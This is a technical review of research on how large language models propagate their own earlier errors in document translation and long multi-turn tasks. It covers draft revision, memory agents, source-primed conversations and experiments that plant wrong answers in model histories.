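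Regeneration also takes a lot of computation. Most windows held at least five earlier sentences, so the reviser wrote six or more sentences for each one it kept. Koneru et al. therefore recommend reusing earlier output or splitting the text into separate chunks.

They also ran Müller and colleagues' pronoun test in two forms. When the system read correct translations of the four preceding sentences and only had to rate the supplied answers, it chose the right pronoun 88.7% of the time. When it translated the whole passage itself, it got 69.7% of the pronouns right. Müller and colleagues had asked in 2018 how far accuracy would drop when a system did this. Some of the 19-point drop may come from errors in the system's earlier translations, but writing a sentence is also harder than choosing between finished ones.

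### Context that a translator has corrected

The last row of the table uses human translations as context, which are normally unavailable for a new document. Post-editing is the exception. Many professional translators work by correcting machine translations one sentence at a time. When they reach sentence 12, they have already corrected sentences 1 to 11, and the system can read those corrections before it revises its draft of that sentence. The translator has to make these corrections anyway, and the system needs no further training to use them as context.

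Koneru and colleagues simulated this by feeding in the reference translation of the preceding sentences. Compared with reuse, BLEU rose from 31.85 to 34.59 and lexical cohesion from 0.63 to 0.73, with smaller gains for pronouns and formality. COMET was 0.8347, up 0.0168 from 0.8179 for the unrevised drafts. The paper's text misstates this gain as 0.268.

As in other experiments with reference context, some of the gain comes from the model learning the human translator's wording. That is useful here, because a translator who has chosen "navire" for "ship" would otherwise have to change every later "bateau".

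The simulation may still exaggerate the gain. People who correct machine output usually keep much of its wording, so their corrections contain less new information than a translation written from scratch. Koneru et al. did not measure how many edits or how much time real translators would save. The system also has to wait for each correction, and any mistake the translator misses stays in the context.

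### Separate drafts or long drafts

Separate drafting may no longer be worthwhile with newer models. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, had nine language models translate fiction in seven language pairs. The models drafted one sentence, one paragraph, or about 2,048 words at a time, then revised their own drafts up to four times. When revising sentence by sentence, a model read the full source and the full existing translation but wrote only one new sentence each time, so revisions in the same round could not affect each other.

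Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, marked the errors. The score is 100 minus the number of errors per 1,000 tokens, where a minor error counts as 1, a major one as 3 and a critical one as 5. The table gives the scores before and after four rounds of sentence-by-sentence revision for the seven models with complete results.

| Model | Sentence drafts | Revised | Long drafts | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
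| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.5 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.4 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 85.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.9 | 76.0 | 74.2 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.3 | 77.1 | 72.7 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.7 | 68.5 | 70.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.1 | 66.7 | 64.4 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.9 | 61.4 | 64.8 | 67.6 |

Long drafts scored 9.2 points higher than sentence drafts on average before revision, and revision reduced the lead to 4.1 points without closing it for any model. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the experiment, scored 90.0 with long drafts and 83.4 with sentence drafts before revision. A model that drafts 2,048 words at once reads far more of its own output than one that drafts a single sentence. If errors in that output did serious harm, long drafts should have scored lower. On BLEU, however, long drafts had no clear advantage, scoring higher than sentence drafts for five of the nine models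 and lower for four.

Dong and colleagues combined the two kinds of draft. They trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral Nemo, to revise translations of news commentary in ten language directions. The scores are COMET averages on a scale of 0 to 100.

| What the model revises | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence drafts | 84.73 | 85.79 |
| Whole-document drafts | 85.19 | 85.61 |
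| Both | 85.63 | 86.51 |

Using both drafts worked best, but this may only be because two drafts are better than one. When translating from German, two different sets of sentence drafts scored 87.76, and one draft of each kind scored 88.02. Into German, the scores were 86.04 and 86.05, respectively. For Llama 3, revising sentence drafts also had no advantage over training the model to translate single sentences directly, which scored 84.76.

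### How much of the document the reviser needs

*Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested whether a reviser benefits from seeing the whole document. Four models revised English-to-Korean machine translations one sentence at a time, with or without the full source document and its draft translation. The models never read their own revisions of other sentences, so an error in one revision could not spread to the others.

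Three professional translators ranked five versions of 886 sentences, with 1 as the best rank. GPT-4o-mini's revisions averaged 2.22 when it was given the document and 2.39 when it wasn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. A human post-editor's version averaged 2.58 and the unrevised machine translation 4.49. The document helped for some sentences. Given the document, GPT-4o-mini translated "What did you plan on using this time?" in a casual tone that fitted the surrounding conversation, and it translated "using" correctly. Without the document, it used a polite form and translated the question as "What were you planning to do?"

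The two open models did much worse when they revised with the document. The unrevised translations scored 25.74 BLEU against the human reference. Qwen2.5-32B scored 24.15 after revising without the document and 13.86 with it, while Llama 3 8B fell from 19.63 to 6.14. Llama 3 8B was poorly suited to the task because it does not officially support Korean and can read only about 8,000 tokens. In one case, a reviser replaced the heading "A final push for female equality" with two sentences about the World Bank, using material from elsewhere in the document. This is a failure to handle long context, since the same drafts did far less harm when the models received them one at a time.

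Including the document also greatly increased the number of tokens used in revision. GPT-4o-mini processed an average of 284 tokens per sentence without it and 15,696 with it, about 55 times as many. A few neighbouring sentences would probably be a better choice for models like these, although Kim and Kim did not test that.

### Corrections or polish

Revision can stop an error from spreading only if the reviser notices and corrects it. Tan and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in more than a million translated words, across the long drafts and the revised versions. The table shows how the scores changed when the prompt simply asked for a better translation.

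| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

Accuracy, which covers mistranslations, omissions and additions, improved only for GPT-OSS-120B, the model with the weakest drafts. The other three models mostly improved style and terminology. In a smaller test, translators compared DeepSeek-V3's drafts and revisions side by side. They preferred the revision's fluency in 76.5% of cases and the draft's in 2.0%. For accuracy, they preferred the revision in 50.0% of cases and the draft in 15.7%. This accuracy preference was much stronger in Spanish, where they chose the revision in 37 of 40 comparisons excluding ties, than in German, where they chose it in 14 of 27.

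In the automatic evaluation, a prompt asking specifically for accuracy raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy score slightly, by 1.0 point, while the general prompt lowered it by 0.2. The general prompt still gave the larger overall gain.

The models' revisions also did not focus on the words to which they had given the lowest probability. Tan et al. tested whether a word's low probability in DeepSeek-V3's draft predicted that the model would later change it. The prediction score was 0.503, where 0.5 is chance.

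They also measured how probable the model considered each translation y, with and without the source x:

s(y | x) = log P(y | x) / |y| and s(y) = log P(y) / |y|

where |y| is the number of tokens. After four rounds of revision, s(y) had risen by 0.057 and s(y | x) had fallen by 0.175. The text had become more probable as ordinary prose but less probable as a translation of the source. Tan et al. take this as evidence that revision favours natural wording over faithfulness. The fall in s(y | x) is weak evidence, however, because the model had written its draft by always choosing the most probable next token given the source. Almost any later change would lower that score.

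A strong model does more than polish when it revises a weak model's drafts. Qwen2.5-14B's long drafts scored 64.8. After DeepSeek-V3 revised them three times, they scored 88.3, close to the 89.8 it reached from its own drafts. In the other direction, a single revision by Qwen2.5-14B lowered DeepSeek-V3's drafts from 85.7 to 75.9. Koneru and colleagues found a similar loss in 2023, when their Llama 2 reviser worked on draft translations of conference talks produced by NLLB, a translation model with 54 billion parameters. BLEU fell from 45.82 to 40.91, and COMET fell slightly.

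## Translating long documents in turns and with memory

Long drafts scored higher than sentence drafts in Tan and colleagues' tests, but a model that translates a whole document at once may leave parts of it out. Many recent systems therefore translate long documents in pieces. Their designers must decide what the model reads from its earlier translation: all of it, a summary, a list of names, a few selected sentences or nothing.

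### A conversation that starts with the whole source

The simplest choice is to keep every request and translation in the conversation. Hu, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) do this in *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents*. They give a chat model the whole source document, then ask it to translate one segment at a time, usually a paragraph. When the model translates paragraph 10, it reads the entire source and its own translations of paragraphs 1 to 9. If the model isn't given the whole source first, it starts translating without having seen the later paragraphs, so it may choose the wrong tense or level of formality.

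The researchers compared four methods on the test set of a 2024 translation competition and averaged the scores over 11 language directions. The table gives BLEU scores, with COMET scores after the slash. They could not compute COMET for whole-document translation because its output was not aligned with the source paragraphs.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
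| Whole document at once | 20.83 | 20.68 | 31.98 |
| Isolated segments | 18.72 / 70.36 | 21.65 / 76.40 | 31.82 / 83.04 |
| Ordinary conversation | 20.37 / 72.37 | 22.85 / 78.40 | 31.74 / 84.30 |
| Source-primed conversation | 21.46 / 74.23 | 23.22 / 78.95 | 32.51 / 84.38 |

The source-primed conversation scored highest with all three models. The paper states that every conversational version beat both alternatives on both scores, but with Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the ordinary conversation had a lower BLEU score than whole-document translation.

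Part of the ordinary conversation's advantage over isolated segments may come from earlier turns serving as examples of the task, as with Gemma 2. When the researchers added three fixed example translations to every prompt, its COMET lead shrank from 2.0 points to 1.0 with Qwen2.5, from 2.0 to 0.6 with Llama and from 1.3 to 0.2 with GPT-4o-mini. Working in segments also reduced omissions. In the ten longest documents, whole-document translations were clearly shorter than the references.

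Hu and colleagues measured average quality, not error propagation. They did not report scores by position in the document or replace earlier answers with corrected ones. Their results suggest that reading earlier turns helped more than it hurt overall, but they don't show how much harm the mistakes in those turns caused.

### What a cache saves

Keeping the whole conversation would take a lot of computation if the model had to process it again for every segment. For each token it reads, a Transformer computes sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. These numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it. If new text is only added at the end of the conversation, the program can store them and reuse them in every later turn.

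Suppose a document has m segments of L tokens each, with translations of the same length. Without a cache, the model processes (2m² + m)L tokens over a source-primed conversation, not counting the instructions. With a cache, it processes each source segment twice (once in the full document and once in its own turn) and each translation once, for a total of 3mL tokens. For 20 segments of 200 tokens, the totals are 164,000 without a cache and 12,000 with one. The model still has to use all the stored tokens to generate each new one, so later turns remain somewhat slower. Hu and colleagues argue for this saving in theory but did not implement a cache.

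Correcting a mistake also means recomputing part of the cache. If someone changes the translation of segment 3, the stored numbers for everything after it are out of date. Regenerating the context for each sentence, as Wu and colleagues did with Llama 2, loses much of the computation saved by caching for the same reason.

### Agents that keep notes

A conversation that keeps all its earlier turns eventually reaches the model's length limit. In *LOONG*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B translate the first 12 chapters of the Chinese novel *Journey to the West* into Portuguese. This kind of conversation exceeded the limit at around line 160 and failed.

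Memory agents avoid this by having the model take notes as it translates and giving it only some of those notes for each new passage. DelTA, a 2025 system with the same first author as Loong, keeps a record of proper nouns and their translations, running summaries in both languages, a short-term memory of the latest sentences, and a long-term memory from which it picks relevant older ones. Peng, Bawden and Yvon (2025), in *Self-Retrieval from Distant Contexts for Document-Level Machine Translation*, point out that assembling all this takes several steps per sentence and a lot of computation.

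Loong stores similar notes but lets the model reject some of them. It handles five sentences at a time:

1. The system retrieves the four summaries and four earlier sentence pairs most similar to the new segment, along with the record of every name that occurs in it.
2. The model goes through the summaries, then the sentence pairs, then the names, and writes a reason for keeping or dropping each item.
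3. It translates the segment with the items it kept.
4. It adds a new summary and the new sentence pairs to the memory, and updates the name records from its own translation.

To train the selection, the researchers sampled seven selections at each step and made five translations with each. The value of a selection A was the average score of its translations:

U(A) = (1/5) Σⱼ COMET(s, tⱼ, t*)

Here, s is the segment, tⱼ is one of the five translations, and t* is the reference. Training then made the best selection more probable and the worst less probable.

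This value depends only on the current segment, so a translation that puts a wrong name into the memory gets no extra penalty in training, even if the name misleads the model for the next hundred sentences. During training, the memory contains translations that the researchers picked by comparing several candidates with the reference, but in use it contains the model's only attempt at each segment. The model therefore trains with a more accurate memory than it will have in use, which is another form of exposure bias.

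Wang, Liu and colleagues tested which parts of Loong mattered by removing them one at a time. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B translating news out of English. GPT-4.1 rated whole documents from 0 to 100 for general quality, cohesion, coherence, style and terminology, and the last column averages those ratings.

| Version | COMET | GPT-4.1 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 86.4 | 73.0 |
| No training | 84.6 | 62.5 |
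| Trained only to translate, without choosing context | 85.9 | 65.6 |
| No summaries | 86.2 | 69.7 |
| No earlier sentence pairs | 86.3 | 70.6 |
| No name records | 86.2 | 72.0 |

Most of the COMET gain comes from training the model just to translate, and choosing context accounts for most of the gain in GPT-4.1's ratings. In the main comparison, DelTA scored 85.5 and 71.2 on this test without any training, better than the untrained version of Loong. Memory also helps less with a stronger model. With Qwen3-14B, translating sentences in isolation scored 87.4 on COMET, compared with 87.5 for DelTA and 87.7 for Loong.

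### A wrong rank in the memory

One published example shows what happens when a mistake enters the notes. The passage is from a war story written in Chinese, and Loong, using Qwen3-8B, had already translated the scenes before it.

| | Human reference | Isolated sentences | Loong's memory | Loong's translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company commander | Captain Boradin Shaw | Captain Borlatan Xiao | Captain Borlatin Xiao | Captain Borlatin Xiao |
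| Tank unit | 1st Armored Platoon | first armor platoon | First armored squad | First Armored Squad |
| Main character | Cohren | Cole, Kolen | Korren | Korren |
| His companion | Nemic | Nimitz | Nemychev | Nemic |

Translating the unit's name as "squad" is a real error, since a squad is much smaller than a platoon. The model had made this error in an earlier scene and stored it. When the unit came up again, the model marked the record as relevant, kept it and repeated the error, although the system that translated isolated sentences wrote "platoon". The record probably caused the repeated error, but this isn't certain, because the isolated-sentence system also translated another platoon as a "squad" in the same passage.

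The model handled the companion's name differently. The memory contained "Nemychev", but the model dropped that record because it treated the companion as unimportant to the scene, and it wrote "Nemic", which matches the reference. In both cases, the model judged the record for relevance and not for correctness.

"Borlatin Xiao" is harder to judge. The Chinese text only approximates the captain's name, so "Xiao" is a reasonable reading, and the memory at least kept the name consistent. It also prevented some of the confusion in the isolated translation, which gives the main character two names and calls his companion "Admiral Nimitz". Wang, Liu and colleagues present the example as a success, and Loong's COMET score for the passage was higher, at 82.4 against 81.1.

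Loong's ablation shows that name records help a little on balance, but it doesn't measure how much the wrong ones hurt, because it removes correct and incorrect records together. Another test added 30 to 50 sentences from unrelated documents to the text. Loong's scores stayed largely stable, while two simpler systems got steadily worse. However, the added sentences were easy to reject as irrelevant, whereas a wrong record about a unit in the current scene is highly relevant. A direct test of the harm from wrong records would be to correct them by hand and translate the passage again.

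### Chunks of similar length

By default, Doc2FRC carries forward only the source, so a mistake in one of its chunks of 256 to 512 tokens cannot reach the next. Simply cutting a text every 512 tokens would often leave a fragment at the end. A document of 1,100 tokens, for example, would become two chunks of about 512 tokens and one of about 76. Doc2FRC instead groups whole sentences so as to minimize

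Σᵢ (lᵢ − 384)²

where lᵢ is the length of chunk i and 384 is the middle of the permitted range. In this example it would make three chunks of about 367 tokens. To avoid trying every grouping, it finds the best grouping of the first sentence, then of the first two, and so on, each time building on the earlier results. If no grouping fits the range, it allows a few exceptions.

On TED talks, Wang and colleagues compared a version of Tower trained on whole documents with one trained on these chunks, which also read the previous source chunk. BLEU rose from 25.78 to 53.18, and runaway repetition fell from 13.64% to 1.07% of outputs. The exact length of the chunks mattered much less. With the same kind of training, simply cutting documents at 512 tokens gave 38.67 BLEU when translating out of English, compared with 39.51 for Doc2FRC, and the two methods were about equal on a new test set of news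 articles.

When the researchers did let Tower read its own previous translation, it might recover only partly from a collapse. In one Korean talk, repetition began in the third of six chunks and took over the fourth. The last two chunks were normal Korean again, but worse than before the collapse. A model with only two states, on track and off track, doesn't account for this lasting drop in quality.

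### Training with and without earlier translations

Whether a model benefits from its earlier translations depends on whether it has learned to use them. Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues built DocBlocks, a training set of news, TED talks, parliamentary debates and novels, for *Multilingual Contextualization of Large Language Models for Document-Level Machine Translation* (2025). They split documents into halves and quarters so that the model practised on texts of different lengths. In other training examples, the model saw up to three earlier chunks with their translations before translating the next.

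The table gives COMET scores for Tower translating in chunks, with and without its own earlier translations in the context.

| Training | Novels: without | Novels: with | TED into English: without | TED into English: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 68.81 | 70.21 | 52.26 | 69.53 |
| Different lengths | 72.38 | 70.34 | 68.97 | 69.45 |
| Earlier chunks as context | 68.80 | 73.11 | 65.37 | 75.04 |
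| Both | 72.86 | 72.93 | 69.21 | 74.48 |

On novels, the model trained on different lengths lost 2 points when it read its earlier translations, while the model trained with earlier chunks gained more than 4. For a model trained both ways, earlier translations made no real difference on novels but added about 5 points on TED talks translated into English. The translations in the training prompts come from a parallel corpus, so training still doesn't expose the model to its own mistakes.

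Reading earlier translations also made the system about ten times slower, from 392 tokens per second to 40. An even slower method, at 17 tokens per second, samples 32 translations of each chunk and keeps the one that agrees best with the others according to COMET or a similar score. This could keep an unusual mistake out of the context, though not one that most of the 32 translations share. Ramos and colleagues did not test whether the method keeps mistakes out.

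### Retrieving distant sentences

A window of recent text drops a term that last appeared 100 sentences ago. Peng and colleagues' system, SELF-RAMT, searches all earlier sentences of the document for up to six that are relevant to the current one and puts them into the prompt with their translations. It chooses them by comparing source sentences, so it can do the whole search before translating anything.

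Their most accurate measure of relevance asks how much easier it is to predict the current sentence x after reading an earlier sentence c:

S(x, c) = [log P(x | c) − log P(x)] / |x|

where |x| is the number of tokens in x and a language model supplies the probabilities. To test it, the researchers shuffled sentences from two TED talks together and retrieved one sentence for the last sentence of the mixture. This measure picked a sentence from the wrong talk 1% of the time, compared with 12% for similarity of meaning, 22% for keyword matching and 52% for random choice. In translation tests with three small models on TED talks and scientific articles, distant sentences chosen this way raised translation scores and made terms more consistent.

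Retrieval changes which sentences an error can affect. Suppose a mathematics article uses "field" in the algebraic sense, which is "corps" in French, and the system writes "champ", the word for a vector field. With a three-sentence window, the mistake soon leaves the context unless the system repeats it. With retrieval, it may come back 150 sentences later, when the article returns to fields and the wrong translation can do the most harm. The system would probably never retrieve an error in a sentence unlike any other. Peng and colleagues also consider a setting in which a translator corrects each sentence before the system can retrieve it, so that it retrieves the right term.

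### Why slow drift is hard to detect

Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that no method of scoring whole documents is universally accepted. The usual methods can disagree sharply. COMET reads at most 512 tokens, so researchers divide a document into overlapping windows and average the scores. On Chinese web novels, Qwen2.5-72B scored 84.85 and GPT-4o 73.66 when COMET judged one sentence at a time. With 512-token windows, GPT-4o scored 73.73 and Qwen2.5-72B 72.13. The program that matched translated sentences to the source before the sentence-level scoring may have caused some of this reversal. Windows can also be mismatched, because after an omission the source, translation and reference windows may cover different passages.

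BLEU also depends on how one combines results across documents. When Tower, trained on whole documents, translated TED talks into English in one go, it scored 17.20 with a method that gives long documents more weight and 37.91 with one that averages over documents. It did badly mainly on long talks, where accumulated errors would also matter most.

BLEU again reflected little of the benefit of context in Hu and colleagues' Chinese-English tests with Llama 3.1 8B. Their source-primed conversation beat translating segments in isolation by 1.0 point on BLEU and by 4.2 points on BlonDe, a metric that checks pronouns, tenses, names and connecting words.

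Measures of consistency have the opposite weakness, since they can reward a mistake for spreading. Wang and colleagues define the consistency of a name w in Doc2FRC's evaluation as

C(w) = (uses of its most common translation) / (all its translated uses)

On this measure, a name mistranslated the same way all ten times scores 1, while a name translated correctly eight times and wrongly twice scores 0.8. A system that corrects an earlier mistranslation therefore scores lower than one that keeps repeating it.

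Averages also hide gradual decline. If the COMET score falls steadily from 86 at the start of a document to 82 at the end, the average is 84, the same as for a system that stays at 84 throughout. Windows don't help if a character's name changes between chapters 1 and 12, because the two versions never appear in the same window.

Wang, Liu and colleagues did track quality through *Journey to the West*, using the average of all scores up to each point. This average responds slowly, and would show only half of the fall in the example above. DelTA's average declined over the 12 chapters while Loong's stayed stable. But the averages also declined for systems that translated sentences or segments in isolation, which never read their earlier output, so the later chapters may be harder to translate. Subtracting the isolated-sentence score from DelTA's score for each passage would allow for that difficulty.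 If the difference still worsened through the novel, DelTA's notes would be the likely cause.

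## A running sum with errors planted in the history

A drop in quality during a long translation can have several causes. Sinha and colleagues avoided much of this ambiguity by using an arithmetic task in which every step is about equally hard and has one right answer. They could then put wrong answers into a model's history and measure the effect on its next answer.

### Keeping a total

The model receives a dictionary of 100 five-letter English words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user names one or more of these words. The model looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total that starts at 0, and replies with only the new total. It needs no outside knowledge because the dictionary is in the prompt, and it doesn't need to plan because the user chooses the words.

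The first two turns below come from the paper's sample prompt. The third is an invented continuation with words from the same dictionary.

| Turn | Words | Calculation | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm (88), coach (−31) | 0 + 88 − 31 | 57 |
| 2 | doubt (−64), cable (−32) | 57 − 64 − 32 | −39 |
| 3 | alone (46), fault (−19) | −39 + 46 − 19 | −12 |

Suppose the model makes a mistake in turn 1 and writes 67, which is 10 too high. Even if it makes no more mistakes, its total in turn 2 (−29) and every later total will also be 10 too high. A comparison with the true totals would therefore count that one mistake as a failure in every later turn.

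To avoid this, Sinha et al. score turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the model changes the previous total by the right amount, whether or not that total was correct, so the answer −29 passes. Bawden and colleagues similarly counted a pronoun as "semi-correct" if it agreed with a wrong noun. However, a model that corrected the earlier error and went back to −39 would fail the turn.

The researchers first gave the models one word per turn and told them to answer without reasoning. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest got the first turn right in every run. But within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy per turn started at 100% and declined steadily. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would have led to the same share of runs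 with a mistake.

Models could look up numbers or add them, either task alone, almost perfectly over long runs when they had no running total to keep. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep the total, their accuracy declined slowly. It fell much faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

### Separating length from mistakes

The decline could come from the growing context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. Let A₁ be turn accuracy in the first turn and A₁₀₀(e) turn accuracy in turn 100 when a share e of the earlier answers is wrong. Then

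harm from length = A₁ − A₁₀₀(0)

harm from errors = A₁₀₀(0) − A₁₀₀(e)

As a made-up example, suppose a model scores 100% in turn 1. In turn 100, it scores 90% after an error-free history and 60% after a history with half the answers wrong. Length would account for the first 10 points lost and errors for the other 30. Both histories have the same number of turns, so length cannot explain the 30-point difference.

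| Models | Turn 100 after an error-free history | Turn 100 after a history with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 and Gemma 3, up to 32 billion parameters | Worse than in turn 1, though less so for larger models | Worse still, and more so as the share of errors rises |
| Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B | Nearly perfect | Worse as the share of errors rises |
| Qwen3 with thinking turned on | Stable | Stable, even if every earlier answer is wrong |

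Length therefore did almost no harm to models with more than 200 billion parameters, at least over 100 turns, but these models still self-conditioned. Sinha et al. state in a figure caption that self-conditioning increases with model size. Part of that increase may reflect larger models' higher starting accuracy, since a model that scores nearly 100% after an error-free history has more accuracy to lose. Sinha et al. also ran the largest models only 20 to 50 times each, so small differences between those models mean little.

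The model did not make the planted errors, but they appeared where its answers normally do. The test shows that wrong answers in that position cause further mistakes. It doesn't show whether the same wrong totals would cause fewer mistakes if the user had written them, or whether a model's own errors, which may come in clusters, would cause more.

### Why wrong answers lead to more wrong answers

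Sinha and colleagues suspect that the cause is how models are trained. Much of that training is predicting the most likely next token, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

This resembles in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Ninety-nine correct turns serve as 99 examples of addition, while turns with wrong answers serve as examples of giving wrong totals. If this account is right, exposure bias is not needed to explain the effect, because even a model that predicted text perfectly would expect a history full of errors to continue with more errors. The researchers compare the effect to findings that a model's personality can drift during a long conversation, in this case towards one that makes errors.

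A side result fits this explanation. When Sinha et al. told Gemma 3 to reason step by step but gave it a history of bare totals, it ignored the instruction and replied with bare totals too. But a format is easier to copy than random mistakes, which have nothing in common except being wrong. A more direct test would plant errors that follow a rule, such as always adding 10 too much. If in-context learning is the cause, the models should then make the same error.

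### Two explanations for the thinking result

Qwen3 has a thinking mode, trained with reinforcement learning, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The history includes the answers from earlier turns without the reasoning. With thinking turned on, accuracy in turn 100 did not depend on how many earlier answers were wrong.

This stability does not mean that the models corrected the planted errors, because a model passes turn 100 by adding the right number to the total from turn 99, even if that total is wrong. Thinking stopped old mistakes from causing new ones but did not remove them from the total.

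Sinha et al. offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, so it may weaken a model's tendency to continue patterns in its context. Alternatively, deleting the earlier reasoning may reduce the influence of past turns and let the model work on each new turn independently. The models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier turns, which fits both explanations.

The same Qwen3 models did self-condition with thinking turned off, so their training does not protect them in general, though it may still protect them when they think. The researchers also gave Gemma 3 histories with computer-generated reasoning that contained errors, and found that step-by-step reasoning did not prevent self-conditioning. But Gemma 3 differed from the thinking models both in its training and in having the old reasoning in its context, so we can't tell from this result which difference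 mattered.

Leaving the earlier reasoning in a thinking model's history could test whether deleting it, as is usually done, helps protect the model from its earlier errors. If flawed reasoning lowered accuracy more than correct reasoning of the same length, the protection would come partly from the deletion. If accuracy stayed the same, training would be the better explanation. The flawed reasoning would have to lead to the wrong total, because correct reasoning followed by a wrong total would test how the model handles a contradiction.

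The reverse test would use a model without this training, with its earlier reasoning deleted and the first few words of reasoning in each reply written for it, so that it could not give only a total. If accuracy stayed stable, that would suggest that the deletion was responsible.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning for conversations in which the user reveals a task bit by bit. The training uses the model's answer to the complete instruction as a standard for its final answer in the conversation. If this made a model stable with its full history in view, that would also support the training explanation. In the same paper, GPT-4o attributed 70 to 90% of wrong final answers to the model's earlier responses, but it made this judgement after the fact, without a corrected history for comparison.

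Thinking also allowed models to add far more numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably handle two words at once without writing out its steps. R1, its thinking counterpart, handled about 200, and GPT-5 handled more than 1,000. A model that writes out intermediate totals has to read them back, so these runs show that a model can build on a lot of its own output when that output is accurate. On harder problems, failed solutions in the context can still mislead reasoning models.

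### Self-checks, shorter histories and voting

Sinha and colleagues tried three other remedies. One was to prompt the model to check its previous total every turn and, if necessary, add up the whole history again. Gemma 3 with step-by-step reasoning did better at first, but the checks used up its context window and its accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 with thinking hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

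Removing older turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when its context held only the most recent turns, and shorter windows helped more. A short window removes old mistakes but also shortens the context, so the gain doesn't measure self-conditioning alone. The method also depends on the task, because the latest total, unlike the latest sentence of a translation, contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

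The researchers also had Gemma 3 12B answer each turn several times and took the most common answer. Voting used about as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would, but it helped only slightly. The model read the same history before giving each answer in a vote, so any bias towards error from that history would affect all of them.

### Agents whose mistakes stay in the world

To look for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, checking for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake or misjudged their progress because of it. The runs came from ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation), GAIA (questions for a general assistant) and WebShop (shopping on a simulated website). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

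They estimate that about 48% of the ALFWorld failures, 20% of the GAIA failures and 33% of the WebShop failures resemble self-conditioning. These figures are much weaker evidence than the running sum, because nobody replaced the early mistakes to see whether the later ones would disappear. An agent may repeat a mistake because the same difficulty keeps coming up. The percentages also cover only failures, so they don't show how often agents recovered.

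Agents' mistakes also differ from wrong totals because they can change things outside the conversation. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using agents that queried tools to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. The researchers stopped 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value, edited the history but left the wrong value in the grid, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured recovery as the share of the next two or three unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, that were correct at the end.

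| History | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a note giving the mistake and the right value | 66% |

The model performed worse even though the rewritten history contained the right value. Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that the model may use its history as a list of what remains to be done, and therefore skip squares that appear finished. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of the loss occurred on other squares. So although replacing errors in the history with correct answers is a good way to measure self-conditioning in a sum, it can make an agent perform worse.

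The same applies to translation. If someone corrects a noun in the model's context but not in the document, the next pronoun may not agree with the noun that readers see.

### A ledger with three kinds of error

A falling score can also combine several kinds of mistake. Serval scored them separately in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026). Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed ledgers of 400 records each, one record per message. For each record, it had to write a counter that increased by 1, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in its history. Serval ran 20 ledgers on each of two machines, with similar results. The figures here are from the first machine unless stated otherwise.

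The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Errors in copying the code or adding the numbers stayed at roughly 0.4% per step, although a modest increase is possible. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse. Its error rate, counting each run only up to its first such error, rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards.

The later steps were also harder. Some codes reappeared after 150 or 300 steps, which could happen only late in the ledger, and the model missed 28 of 160 such repeats after step 200. When a code reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. It also reported new codes as duplicates once in the first half of the ledgers and 39 times in the second.

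Serval then counted only steps at which the history contained no errors of any kind, to check whether self-conditioning explained the rise. Duplicate errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, and on the other machine from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414. The counts are small, but they suggest that the rise did not depend on earlier errors. Larger models made far fewer first errors after step 173, with a rate of 1.3% per step for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.16% for the 14-billion one and 0.05% for the 32-billion one. This is consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding that larger models handle length better.

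Serval also planted an error in the counter by adding 10 to one of the model's answers after step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. For example, it might answer 143 after 142, when the right answer was 133. Sinha and colleagues' scoring would count each of those later answers as correct, because the model still added 1 each time. A wrong value can therefore persist through a whole document without any self-conditioning.

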